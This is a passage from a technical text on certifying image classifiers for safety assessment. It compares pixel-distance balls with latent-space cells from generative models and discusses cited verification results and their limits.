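Even if edited digits never turn up in use, and so add nothing to pmi, they show that an assessor cannot assume a single correct answer for the whole ball. Random samples are unlikely to reveal the problem, because changing the correct label takes many coordinated pixel changes. A check therefore needs a program or a person to search for edits that change the label, and people to judge whether they do.

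Changes within the usual radius for colour photographs, 8/255, can also leave an image that no longer fits its label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network within this radius and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the altered images. By their criterion, 727 of these images, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of those cases, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as the network.

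The raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the attack caused most of the confusion, although some CIFAR photographs are hard to recognise even unaltered. The panel was small, with only three colleagues. The count may also be too low, because the attack was designed to fool the network and the raters saw only the images on which it succeeded.

A radius of 8/255 is therefore too small to include a brightening of 0.1 and, for some photographs, too large to guarantee a single label. For those photographs, no radius can both include the brightening and guarantee a single label.

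L2 distance has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and the L2 distance between the two images was 19. If the photograph has the common size of 224 by 224 pixels and values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.05 produces about the same distance.

### What measured separation can establish

These label changes seem to conflict with r-separation, the finding that images of different classes lie far apart. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between differently labelled images in four collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs).

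| Collection | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Half the smallest CIFAR-10 distance is 0.106, more than three times the usual radius. The findings are still compatible, because Yang and colleagues compared collected images with one another, while an attack produces new images. Separation implies that two collected images in the same small ball have the same label, but it does not determine the correct label of an altered image in that ball.

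The figure for SVHN also depends on leaving out three of its 73,257 training images. Two are copies of one picture with different labels, and the third is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has similar exceptions. Leaving such images out is reasonable when describing a typical data set, but an assessor should look at them before removing them. They may be labelling mistakes or ambiguous scenes of a kind that will also occur when the network is in use.

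The smallest distance in a sample can only stay the same or fall as the sample grows, so it is an optimistic estimate of the true gap. It is safer to estimate how often smaller distances will occur. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was closer than 0.22 to a training image with a different label. If the test images are independent draws from the operational profile, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of future images will be that close to one. Zhao and colleagues recommend re-estimating r as labelled data accumulate and redrawing the cells if it changes significantly.

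Examples with different labels are not always well separated, either. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that five of thirteen data sets contained examples with very similar features but different labels, mostly because the features had been reduced to yes-or-no values.

Even in a separated collection, an image can be closer to an image from another class than to any other image from its own. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment. It can cause an assessor to mislabel a new cell by copying the label of the nearest known image, so the assessor should first test how often that rule is right on images with known labels.

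### What uniform noise represents

An assessor who samples from a ball instead of verifying it has to choose a distribution. Zhao and colleagues use a uniform one, arguing that images this similar differ only by noise. They add that the real situation may vary and that a safety case has to justify the assumption.

Sampling evenly from an L-infinity ball changes every pixel value independently, with every amount within the radius equally likely. The result looks like faint static. For a CIFAR photograph and a radius of 8/255, the change in each value has a standard deviation of about 4.6 brightness steps. These changes mostly cancel out across the picture, so the change in the photograph's average brightness has a standard deviation of only about 0.08 steps. A change of one full step would be twelve standard deviations, so it would practically never appear in a sample.

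The ball contains the photograph brightened by eight steps, but uniform sampling gives such images almost no weight. Suppose a network fails whenever the whole picture brightens or darkens by more than five steps. Uniform sampling would estimate its failure rate in this ball as practically zero, but the true rate is 3/8 if the lighting in real use varies evenly between eight steps darker and eight steps brighter.

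Real camera noise differs from uniform static because its strength depends on the amount of light, and because image compression alters neighbouring pixels together. An assessor with access to the camera can photograph a still scene repeatedly, subtract the average image from each photograph and sample noise from the differences.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a network gives the same answer when an input changes at random, according to a stated distribution within a stated radius. A cell failure rate instead compares the network's answers with the correct label. The guide leaves the choice of radius and distribution to each application. Ten of the thirteen entries in its table of estimation methods use pixel noise, and only two use changes such as rotation.

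### Whether robustness in balls carries over to natural change

Checking pixel balls could still be useful if networks that do well on these checks also cope better with real variation. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this on 204 ImageNet classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. More accurate networks usually do better on every test set, so the researchers first estimated how well a standard network of the same accuracy would do on the new images. They call any improvement over that estimate effective robustness.

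One of the new test sets was ImageNetV2, which reproduces the ImageNet test set with newly collected photographs. Effective robustness on it had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to attacks inside norm balls, so a network's resistance to the attacks was almost no help in predicting how it would handle the new photographs.

The results were better for the video frames that Shankar and colleagues collected. Taori and colleagues scored each network on the worst frame in each set. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from the most damaging changes that an attack can find in the ball, did 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points better than expected on the two video collections. But this training also lowers ordinary accuracy, and these networks were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same type of network without it.

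The one clear exception was a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, on which one adversarially trained network did 22.7 points better than expected and 5.7 points better than its ordinary counterpart. This may be because adversarial training makes networks depend less on texture, which a drawing changes while keeping the shape. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It compared resistance to attacks with scores on 106 benchmarks, and many of the strongest correlations were with tests of texture bias.

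Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied images far from any training photograph. They took four ImageNet networks trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the networks confidently labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's label matched an individual person's choice on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to make it disagree with another network. The other participants' majority choice matched the individual's on 85.0% to 86.8%.

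The average agreement over the four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks being compared always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The individual figures were also near 50%, which shows that none of the four was much closer to human judgement than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. A network can evidently be stable within a small ball around each photograph and still have class boundaries elsewhere that people would not draw.

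All these studies measured robustness by attacking the networks, not by proof. A proof would establish how a network behaves everywhere inside the ball, but it would not make the ball more relevant to natural change.

### Other ways to measure image distance

An ideal distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Anyone who had one could store a single labelled example of each class and classify every new image perfectly by finding the nearest example. Practical alternatives therefore correct particular faults of pixel distance, and each makes verification harder.

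Structural similarity compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two images, one small window at a time. If a window's average brightness rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and its contrast and pattern stay the same, the brightness term is 2 · 0.5 · 0.6 / (0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.98 out of 1, and the other terms remain at 1. Brightening that takes a photograph far outside an L-infinity ball can therefore barely change the score. The measure still compares pixels at matching positions, so a small shift of fine detail can lower the score sharply. The images above a chosen score do not form a box, and a verifier would have to bound products and quotients of many pixel values.

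Learned perceptual distances compare a trained network's internal responses to two images. Developers can adjust the comparison to match human judgements of similarity, which makes it more tolerant of small shifts and changes in texture. But a cell defined this way depends on a second network, which can make errors and may respond similarly to images that people would label differently. A verifier has to reason about both networks together.

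Wasserstein distance treats brightness as sand and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into the other. Moving a pen stroke by one pixel takes little work, so this distance corrects the worst fault of L-infinity distance. It handles added light poorly because the standard version requires both images to have the same total brightness. A small movement of ink can also close the gaps in a 3 and turn it into an 8. Linear constraints, which suit many verifiers, can describe a Wasserstein ball, but a full description needs one variable for every pair of pixels, or 614,656 for an MNIST digit.

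Sampling is less demanding than proof, because the assessor only has to generate images and measure their distances.

### When pixel balls are the right choice

Pixel balls suit disturbances that are small at every pixel, such as weak sensor noise, rounding and mild compression. They also cover small disturbances that a list of named conditions might omit, because a certificate at 8/255 holds for any cause that changes each pixel value by at most eight steps. The distance check shows which known disturbances stay within that limit.

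Attackers are another reason to use pixel distance. Shankar and colleagues point out that carefully constructed pixel changes are unlikely to arise naturally, but an attacker who can alter the image file will look for them. A failure that affects one image in a trillion can therefore matter a great deal under attack, even if it hardly matters under random noise. Zhao's 2025 guide links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says that defences against bounded pixel changes can address tampering but give less protection against natural variation such as lighting and weather.

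Finally, the set is unambiguous, so assessors who use the same image, radius and distance measure will agree on whether any other image belongs to the ball, and can repeat the proof. They can use the certificate as evidence about small pixel disturbances, and estimate the effects of lighting, movement and weather separately.

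## Defining cells in the latent space of a generative model

Lighting, movement and weather change thousands of pixel values together, in patterns that are hard to express as a limit on each pixel. A generative model learns such patterns from photographs and can represent an image as a short list of numbers, which is a point in its latent space. A small change to those numbers usually produces another plausible image, so an assessor can divide the latent space into regions and treat each one as a cell.

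### Building the cells

1. Train a generative model on images from use, or choose one trained on similar images. A common choice is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains an encoder and a decoder together. Its training includes a penalty that pushes the latent points towards a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator but no encoder, so the assessor has to add one.
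2. Encode the recorded images, so that each becomes a latent point.
3. Divide the latent space. The simplest division is a grid whose outermost intervals have no outer limit, so that every point falls in some cell.
4. Give each cell a correct label, using people's labels for the images in it. If a cell contains images with different labels, split it or treat it as a failure.
5. Estimate the probability of each cell from the share of operational images that the encoder places in it.
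6. Check the classifier in each cell, either by proof or by decoding random points from the region and counting errors.

Dividing the latent space into cells gives a true partition, because the encoder maps every image to one point and every point lies in one cell. Sampling is also easier to justify than in a pixel ball, because the assessor can fit a density to the latent points of operational images and draw from it. Common variations then appear more often than rare ones.

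A latent space has far fewer cells than pixel space, but the number still grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The encoder that Dong and colleagues trained for an underwater robot produces eight numbers. Dividing each number into ten intervals gives 10^8 cells, and a single machine checking one cell per second would need just over three years to check them all. With 16 numbers there are 10^16 cells, which would take more than 300 million years. A collection of 10,000 images can occupy at most 0.01% of the 10^8 cells, so most cells would have no label and no direct evidence about their probability.

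*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines cells without using a grid. It builds convex polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in many dimensions, from the encoded images and checks a vehicle's controller over each one. It then repeats the process with images that have altered brightness or added motion blur. Neither change affects the correct driving action, so the same requirement applies to these images.

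### Segments, axes and boxes

Most research has verified smaller latent sets around individual images. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) describes three shapes for these sets, where e(x) is the latent point of image x.

A segment joins the latent points of two images that differ in the way the assessor wants to test, such as a face turned left and the same face turned right. It contains the points

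z = e(x1) + α · (e(x2) − e(x1)), with α between 0 and 1

If the model has learned the change well, the points in between decode to the intermediate poses.

An axis set varies one coordinate and holds the others fixed. This is only useful if the coordinate has a meaning, so Hanspal and Lomuscio used labelled examples to train some coordinates to each control a particular change, such as rotation or viewing angle. The set can then include an object in poses that the data set doesn't contain for that object.

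A box, called a region, contains every latent point whose coordinates all lie within ε of the corresponding coordinates of e(x). It is an L-infinity ball meant to capture the ordinary variations of the image all at once.

Only the box can serve as a cell in the sum for pmi. A segment has no volume, so under any ordinary probability density the chance that the next input's latent point lies on it is zero. The same is true of an axis set, unless the assessor lets the other coordinates vary. Segments and axis sets are therefore best treated as a sample of variations, like balls around test images. If the pairs of images come from use, the average failure rate over many segments measures how well the classifier handles that kind of change.

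### Verifying the decoder and classifier together

The most direct way to verify a classifier on a latent region is to connect the decoder's output to the classifier's input and run the verifier on the joined network, with the region as its set of inputs. The joined network has only a few input variables, but the verifier has to analyze the decoder as well as the classifier.

The decoder also bends a simple latent region into a complicated set of images, which makes the bounds from the previous sections less effective. Take a picture with three pixels in a row and a decoder with one latent number z, between 0 and 2:

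x1 = ReLU(1 − z)

x3 = ReLU(z − 1)

x2 = 1 − x1 − x3

The picture is (1, 0, 0) at z = 0, (0, 1, 0) at z = 1 and (0, 0, 1) at z = 2, so a single bright dot moves from left to right. Suppose the classifier outputs "two dots" if the smaller of x1 and x3 is above 0.25, and "one dot" otherwise. The task is to prove that it outputs "one dot" for every z.

Interval bounds allow x1 and x3 to take any value from 0 to 1, so they can't rule out that both are bright. Linear bounds also fail, because they enclose the pictures in a convex set. Any convex set that includes both end pictures also includes their average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two dots. The proof succeeds if the verifier splits the latent range at z = 1. Then x3 is 0 in the left half and x1 is 0 in the right half, so the smaller of the two is always 0.

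Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) describe the same difficulty with faces in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*. The average of a face turned left and a face turned right is a nonsensical double image, and every method based on convex sets has to include it. Their verifier, ApproxLine, instead propagates a line segment in latent space through the joined network. It cuts the segment wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so each piece passes through the layer as a straight line. A decoder can produce a very large number of pieces, so ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes and propagates those as intervals.

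ApproxLine can also calculate how much of a segment gets the required answer. It weights each piece by its share of the original segment. The verifier can work out exactly which part of each straight piece gets that answer. A box counts towards the lower bound only if all of it gets that answer, and towards the upper bound if any of it does.

Mirman and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, using a 74,128-neuron decoder and a 24,676-neuron network that detects 40 attributes. On average, the upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart after under 30 seconds. Random sampling often failed to reach the same precision with 99.99% confidence within the 60-second limit. In one example, they added a moustache to a face by moving its latent point along a path. The detector's predictions for 30 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole path. Its prediction for "no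 beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

These bounds give an assessor a failure rate with no sampling error. If adding a moustache shouldn't affect the answer about a beard, the failure rate on that path is about 0.165. This figure assumes that every point on the path is equally likely, which the generative model doesn't guarantee.

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presented a successor called GenProve. It was still much better at bounding a failure rate than at proving that no failure exists. Hanspal and Lomuscio report that it completely verified 23.8% of the segments in an experiment with a network of 64,000 activations (the outputs of its hidden units).

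### When a change follows a straight line

A segment between two latent points represents a real change only if the points in between show that change and nothing else. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) introduces GCert, a method that sets two conditions for this.

The first is independence, which means that moving in the latent direction for one change, such as rotation, should not change other properties of the image. Otherwise, a segment meant to test rotation might also change the object's colour, and the assessor wouldn't know which change caused a failure.

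The other condition is continuity, which means that a small step in latent space should produce a small change in the image, so that the path passes through every intermediate stage. Ordinary decoders are continuous in the mathematical sense, but a very steep one can turn one object into another over a tiny latent distance. GCert adds a term to the generative model's training that discourages such abrupt changes.

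If both conditions hold, a change of strength δ moves the latent point from z to z + δ·v, where v is the direction for that change. The points for all strengths from zero to a chosen maximum therefore form a line segment. In pixel space, a change such as rotation follows a complicated curve, because each pixel brightens and darkens as edges pass over it. A line segment is also an easy input for exact verification, and GCert completed its exact checks in under four seconds.

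GCert also bounds the inputs more tightly than DeepG, an earlier method for geometric changes that encloses the rotated or shifted images in linear bounds on each pixel. In two comparisons, the width of the bounds fell from 0.120 with DeepG to 0.075 with GCert, and from 0.144 to 0.087. These are reductions of about 40%. The figure in the paper's introduction, around 60% tighter, matches how much wider DeepG's bounds were than GCert's (60% and 66%).

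The proof is exact for a given segment, but the evidence for the two conditions is weaker. The training term encourages continuity without guaranteeing it, and GCert checks the result by sampling. An assessor who relies on the method should therefore report the sampling results alongside the certificates.

### Learning fog and rotation from examples

A general model of faces or traffic signs learns many kinds of variation at once. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, instead trained a separate generator for each kind of change. Each one is a conditional VAE, which takes an original image as well as a latent point and produces an altered version of that image. The set to verify around an image x is

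S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z · σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here G is the generator, μ(x) and σ(x) are the centre and scale that the encoder assigns to x, and δ is the latent radius.

Many generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and verifiers built for ReLU networks can't represent it exactly. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that doesn't lie on the true curve, they add a bound made of two line segments that excludes it and run the verifier again. On one pair of MNIST networks, this refinement raised the average radius that the verifier could prove for shear, a sideways slant, from 0.139 to 0.157.

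They also tried to verify ordinary classifiers on the first 100 correctly classified test images for each kind of change. The table shows how many of the 100 they could verify.

| Images and change | Latent radius 0.1 | Latent radius 0.2 | Latent radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
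| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The brightness results are encouraging, since pixel boxes failed on the same kind of change. But a latent radius has no physical unit. A radius of 0.1 may correspond to a large rotation but a very thin fog. It may not correspond to the same rotation for two digits either, because the encoder sets the scale separately for each image. The rows therefore can't show whether a classifier is more robust to fog than to rotation. To use them, an assessor would have to decode images at the edge of each set and measure how far the digit has turned or how thick the fog is.

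Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the generator's quality. They suggest examining each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps only when verification fails, since a successful proof produces no image to inspect.

### Verifying without the decoder

The decoder accounts for much of the computation in joined verification because it has to expand a few numbers into thousands of pixel values. The classifier then reduces those pixels to a few numbers again. Two methods avoid generating pixels by defining the latent space on the classifier's internal features.

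In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) present AuditAI, a method in which the classifier and the generative model share an encoder. The encoder maps an image to a latent point. One branch predicts the label from that point, and another reconstructs the image. Verification only has to follow a range of latent values through the branch that predicts the label. Training also rewards the classifier for answers that are easy to verify.

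The method worked on larger images than earlier latent verification, but only for modest changes. For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the verifier could not guarantee 2% of test images at a latent radius of 0.5, 12% at 1.0 and 43% at 2.0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also asked people to tell generated X-rays from real ones. People did little better than chance up to a radius of 1.0, but were right more than 70% of the time from 4.0 upwards. The team recommends leaving the unrealistic ranges out of the classifier's specification.

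AuditAI requires the developer to build the classifier around the shared encoder. Hanspal and Lomuscio instead add a part to the classifier, although they note that the original network may need training as part of the combined system.

1. Split the classifier in two. The early layers turn the image into a list of features, and the remaining layers, the task head, turn the features into a label.
2. Train an encoding head that maps the features to a latent point with the same number of coordinates. The head must be invertible, so that every latent point corresponds to exactly one list of features.
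3. Train a decoder to turn latent points into images. The assessor uses it to inspect the latent space and to display counterexamples, but not in the proof.
4. Choose a latent region. Run the encoding head backwards to obtain the matching set of features, and verify the task head on that set.

Suppose the features are f1 and f2, the encoding head computes z1 = f1 + f2 and z2 = f1 − f2, and the task head answers "A" when 2·f1 − f2 is positive. Inverting the encoding head gives f1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and f2 = (z1 − z2)/2, so the task head's score is 0.5·z1 + 1.5·z2. In a box of radius 0.1 around the latent point (1, 0), the lowest score is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3. Because this is positive, we can prove without using pixels that the answer is "A" throughout the box.

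Hanspal and Lomuscio compared this with joined verification on 100 segments, each connecting the latent point of a face to that of its mirror image. The classifier had to give the same answer along each whole segment.

| Image size | Network that the verifier analysed | Activations | Proved | Average time per proof | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | small decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 6.8 s | 39 | 0 |
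| 64 × 64 | deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 22.3 s | 29 | 7 |
| 64 × 64 | ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | none | 42 | 58 |
| 64 × 64 | inverted head, 32 dimensions | 64 | 99 | 0.4 s | 1 | 0 |
| 64 × 64 | inverted head, 392 dimensions | 1,300 | 91 | 2.7 s | 9 | 0 |
| 128 × 128 | small decoder and classifier | 86,000 | 59 | 32.8 s | 41 | 0 |
| 128 × 128 | ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 475,000 | 0 | none | 21 | 79 |
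| 128 × 128 | inverted head, 392 dimensions | 648 | 96 | 1.9 s | 4 | 0 |

The largest decoder produced the most realistic images, but the verifier couldn't complete any proofs with it. The inverted head was fast even for deep classifiers. With ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 networks for faces, traffic signs and 3D objects, it proved 92% to 96% of segments in less than five seconds each.

The difference in speed is convincing, though the experiment ran on an ordinary processor with VeriNet, a verifier first described in 2020. Current tools would probably handle the joined networks better. The difference in the share proved is harder to interpret because the two methods check different sets. The shortest inverted head is also close to linear, and a purely linear network that gives the same label at both ends of a segment must give that label everywhere in between. This probably accounts for part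 of the 99% success rate, and that part is weak evidence of how the whole classifier handles a turning head. Moving the split to an earlier layer makes the test more demanding and includes more of the classifier in the proof.

The verifier's counterexamples are latent points at which the task head fails. Because the decoder is not an exact inverse of the encoder, the full classifier may still label the picture decoded from such a point correctly. It misclassified the decoded pictures for only 34% of the counterexamples for faces, compared with 70% for clothing and 85% for traffic signs. A short search around the points whose pictures it had labelled correctly raised these figures to between 92% and 100%.

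### What a latent certificate states

For joined verification, the certificate states that the classifier gives a specified label to the decoder's output G(z) for every latent point z in a specified region. It covers only the images that the decoder produces from that region.

This usually excludes the photograph at the centre. Decoding its latent point produces a slightly different, often blurrier image, and the proof applies to that image. An eight-dimensional latent space can only produce an eight-dimensional family of images. A camera image of 196,608 values almost never belongs to this family exactly, because it also contains noise and fine detail. To apply the certificate to photographs, an assessor needs separate evidence that the classifier assigns the same class to each photograph and its decoded version.

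With an invertible encoding head, the certificate covers every input whose features the head maps into the region, including the original photograph. Faults in the decoder don't affect the proof. But the certificate may also cover images that look nothing like the photograph, if the classifier's early layers produce similar features for them. Whether all of these inputs should get the same label depends on the encoder.

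Neither certificate covers arbitrary small pixel changes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues altered the brightness of photographs of towers and judged that an attacker could change the classifier's answer for 96 of 1,000 images certified at a latent radius of 0.5. They used bound propagation, which is incomplete, so the true number may be lower.

As with pixel balls, a certificate for the correct label means a failure rate of zero on the inputs it covers. After finding a counterexample, the assessor has to estimate the failure rate by sampling or by a method such as ApproxLine.

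### The effect of latent dimension

A latent space with more dimensions can represent more kinds of variation, but its boxes are much harder to verify. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a radio system. The transmitter encodes an image as a short list of numbers, and the receiver decodes the list and classifies the result. An attacker can add limited noise to the numbers in transit. Each verification problem is to determine whether the classification stays the same for every permitted combination of image blur, attacker's noise and ordinary radio noise.

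They ran 300 problems at each of three latent dimensions, using two leading verifiers.

| Latent dimensions | Proved by NeuralSAT | Counterexamples | Timeouts | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 | 98 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 | 13 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 | 1 |

The counterexample and timeout counts in the table are NeuralSAT's. Le and colleagues conclude that the 16-dimensional system is more secure, but the table supports only the conclusion that it is easier to verify. Both verifiers found slightly more counterexamples at 16 dimensions than at 64, and the drop in proofs at 64 comes almost entirely from timeouts. Nobody knows how many of the 205 unresolved cases at 64 dimensions are safe.

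Part of the effect may also come from the size of the boxes. The study limits the noise in each coordinate separately, so for the same limit a 64-dimensional box has twice the diagonal of a 16-dimensional one. Raising the noise limit had a different effect from adding dimensions. In another set of 300 problems, NeuralSAT's proofs fell from 81 at the lowest limit to 35 at the highest, while its counterexamples rose from 66 to 125.

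The systems in this study had only about 160,000 parameters, so network size can't explain the timeouts. Hanspal and Lomuscio's results suggest that the cause is the number of coordinates that vary at once. Their segments remained easy to verify in latent spaces of up to 1,024 dimensions, because only one quantity changes along a segment. When they let all the coordinates vary in a box, using 32-dimensional heads, they could verify a radius of at most 0.01, and for fewer than 10% of the images.

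Such a box is far too small to be useful as a cell. If the latent points follow a standard normal distribution in 32 dimensions, a box of radius 0.01 at the centre, where the distribution is densest, contains about 10^−67 of the probability. In eight dimensions, a box of radius 0.5 at the centre contains about 0.05%, and one of radius 0.1 contains about two billionths. An assessor who wants verified boxes to cover a meaningful share of the operational profile therefore needs a latent space with very few dimensions, but its decoder will leave out more of the variation in real images.

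*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) avoids following bounds through the networks by applying randomised smoothing in latent space. It adds the noise to the latent point instead of the pixels, so the certified radius is an L2 distance between latent points. The paper uses this method to compare standard classifiers with ones that first identify named concepts and then derive the label from them. It also certifies how many of those concepts can flip without changing the label.

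Latent smoothing also works with decoders that are too large for exact verification. As in pixel space, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to encode each photograph, decode many noisy versions of its latent code and use the classifier's majority answer.

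## Checking what a latent cell includes and leaves out

A latent certificate is useful only if the images in the cell match the images the network will receive in use. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes this point about controllers that steer by camera, where a proof holds for the real system only to the extent that the model of the camera and scene is accurate. An assessor can test the match with recorded images, human labellers and some calculation, mostly without running a verifier.

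### Images the decoder cannot reproduce

A real image may have no close counterpart anywhere in the decoder's output. Measuring reconstruction error on fresh data from use reveals this.

1. Collect recent operational images that played no part in training the generative model.
2. Encode and decode each one.
3. Measure the distance between each image and its reconstruction. Report night, rain and other conditions separately, because an overall average can hide a rare condition that the model reproduces badly.
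4. Run the classifier on both versions and count how often its answer changes.

The errors can be large compared with the radius of a pixel ball. For one of their face models, Hanspal and Lomuscio report an average error of 0.064 per pixel value on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight brightness steps. Over a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, this gives an L2 distance of about 3.5. Randomised smoothing could certify a radius of at most 1.9 in the earlier example, so a pixel certificate around such a reconstruction would usually not cover the original photograph. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* leaves reducing this error to future work.

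The assessor also needs a limit above which a reconstruction error counts as too large. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes how SelfOracle, a tool for detecting unusual inputs, sets this limit. It fits a gamma distribution to the errors on the training images and chooses the limit that a given share of them, say 1%, would exceed. If 6% of new operational images have errors above the limit, the model probably represents part of the operational profile badly. A cautious assessor would add the whole 6% to the uncovered probability.

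### Cells that miss intended images or include others

A latent cell can have the wrong contents even when the decoder is good. Hanspal and Lomuscio call an encoding incomplete if some intended images fall outside the latent set, and loose if the set also contains points that correspond to unintended images.

You can test a cell for missing images by encoding real examples of the intended variation and checking where they fall in latent space. Hanspal and Lomuscio did this for changes of pose. They encoded images of intermediate poses and measured how far each one lay from the segment joining the two extreme poses. They divided each distance by the square root of the number of latent dimensions to compare models of different sizes. Most distances were low compared with those of an untrained baseline, and they fell further when training encouraged the encoder and decoder to reverse each other.

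These distances also need comparing with the size of the cell. A normalised distance of 0.1 is small compared with the spread of a standard normal distribution, but it is ten times the radius of the largest latent box that Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify. Real intermediate poses at that distance would lie outside any box of that size centred on a point on the segment.

A small radius can exclude whole kinds of variation. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a conditional VAE on CIFAR-10 photographs with twelve kinds of corruption. A latent radius of 5 included all the examples of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but left out fog, frost and snow. An assessor who certified that cell as covering "blur and weather" would not have checked any fog, frost or snow. With randomised smoothing, they certified 39.4% of test images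 at radius 3.9, which contains half of the encoded corruptions, but none at radius 10.2, which contains three quarters.

To test for unintended images, decode points from all over the cell, including its corners and edges, and have people look at the results.

### Conditions for a learned set to contain the intended variation

Wong and Kolter also propose two formal conditions on what a learned set should contain. They start from pairs of images, each made up of an original x and a real altered version x̃, such as the same room under another lamp. S(x) is the set of images the decoder produces from a latent ball for x.

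- **Necessary subset.** For a pair (x, x̃), some image x′ in S(x) lies within a chosen error δ of x̃.
- **Sufficient likelihood.** When latent points come from the model's own distribution, cut off at the radius of the ball, the model gives x̃ at least a stated average probability density.

The necessary-subset condition means that the set contains something close to each real alteration, which supports searching it for the worst case. Sufficient likelihood means that real alterations are reasonably probable under the model, which supports sampling from it.

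They prove that a well-trained conditional VAE meets both conditions. The argument for the necessary subset is short. During training, the encoder sees both images of a pair and produces a distribution of latent points. Let E be the average squared error when the decoder rebuilds x̃ from points drawn from that distribution. Take a ball that holds a share 1 − α of the distribution. At least one point in the ball must have an error of no more than

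δ = E / (1 − α)

With α = 0.5, for example, some point in the ball has an error of at most 2E. If every point in the ball had a larger error, the average would exceed E.

This ball is centred where the encoder puts the pair, whereas S(x) has to be built from x alone. Training penalises the difference between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence in latent dimension i is at most K_i/2, the point lies within a radius of

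ε = B · r + √(K_1 + K_2 + … + K_k)

of the centre that the model computes from x. Here r is the radius that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, k is the number of latent dimensions, and B is a constant that depends on the K_i.

The theorem therefore guarantees that a close match exists for every pair on which the training errors are small. The assessor has to measure whether they are also small for new pairs, using images that the model has not seen. Wong and Kolter did this, with encouraging results for lighting. They used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and the average squared error per pixel value was 0.006 on 30 held-out scenes. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions it was 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means a typical difference of 0.07, or 18 brightness steps, so a classifier could still treat the real image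 differently from its closest match.

The theorem also doesn't limit what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error shrinks towards zero while the largest error grows without limit. A decoder could therefore have a low average error and still produce nonsense at a few latent points, which a verifier would have to include. In the CIFAR-10 set, the largest error that a search found was 0.17, over thirty times the error of the closest match. Some of that difference is intended, since a foggy image should differ from a blurred one. Only inspection can separate this useful variety from nonsense.

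### Attributes that disappear

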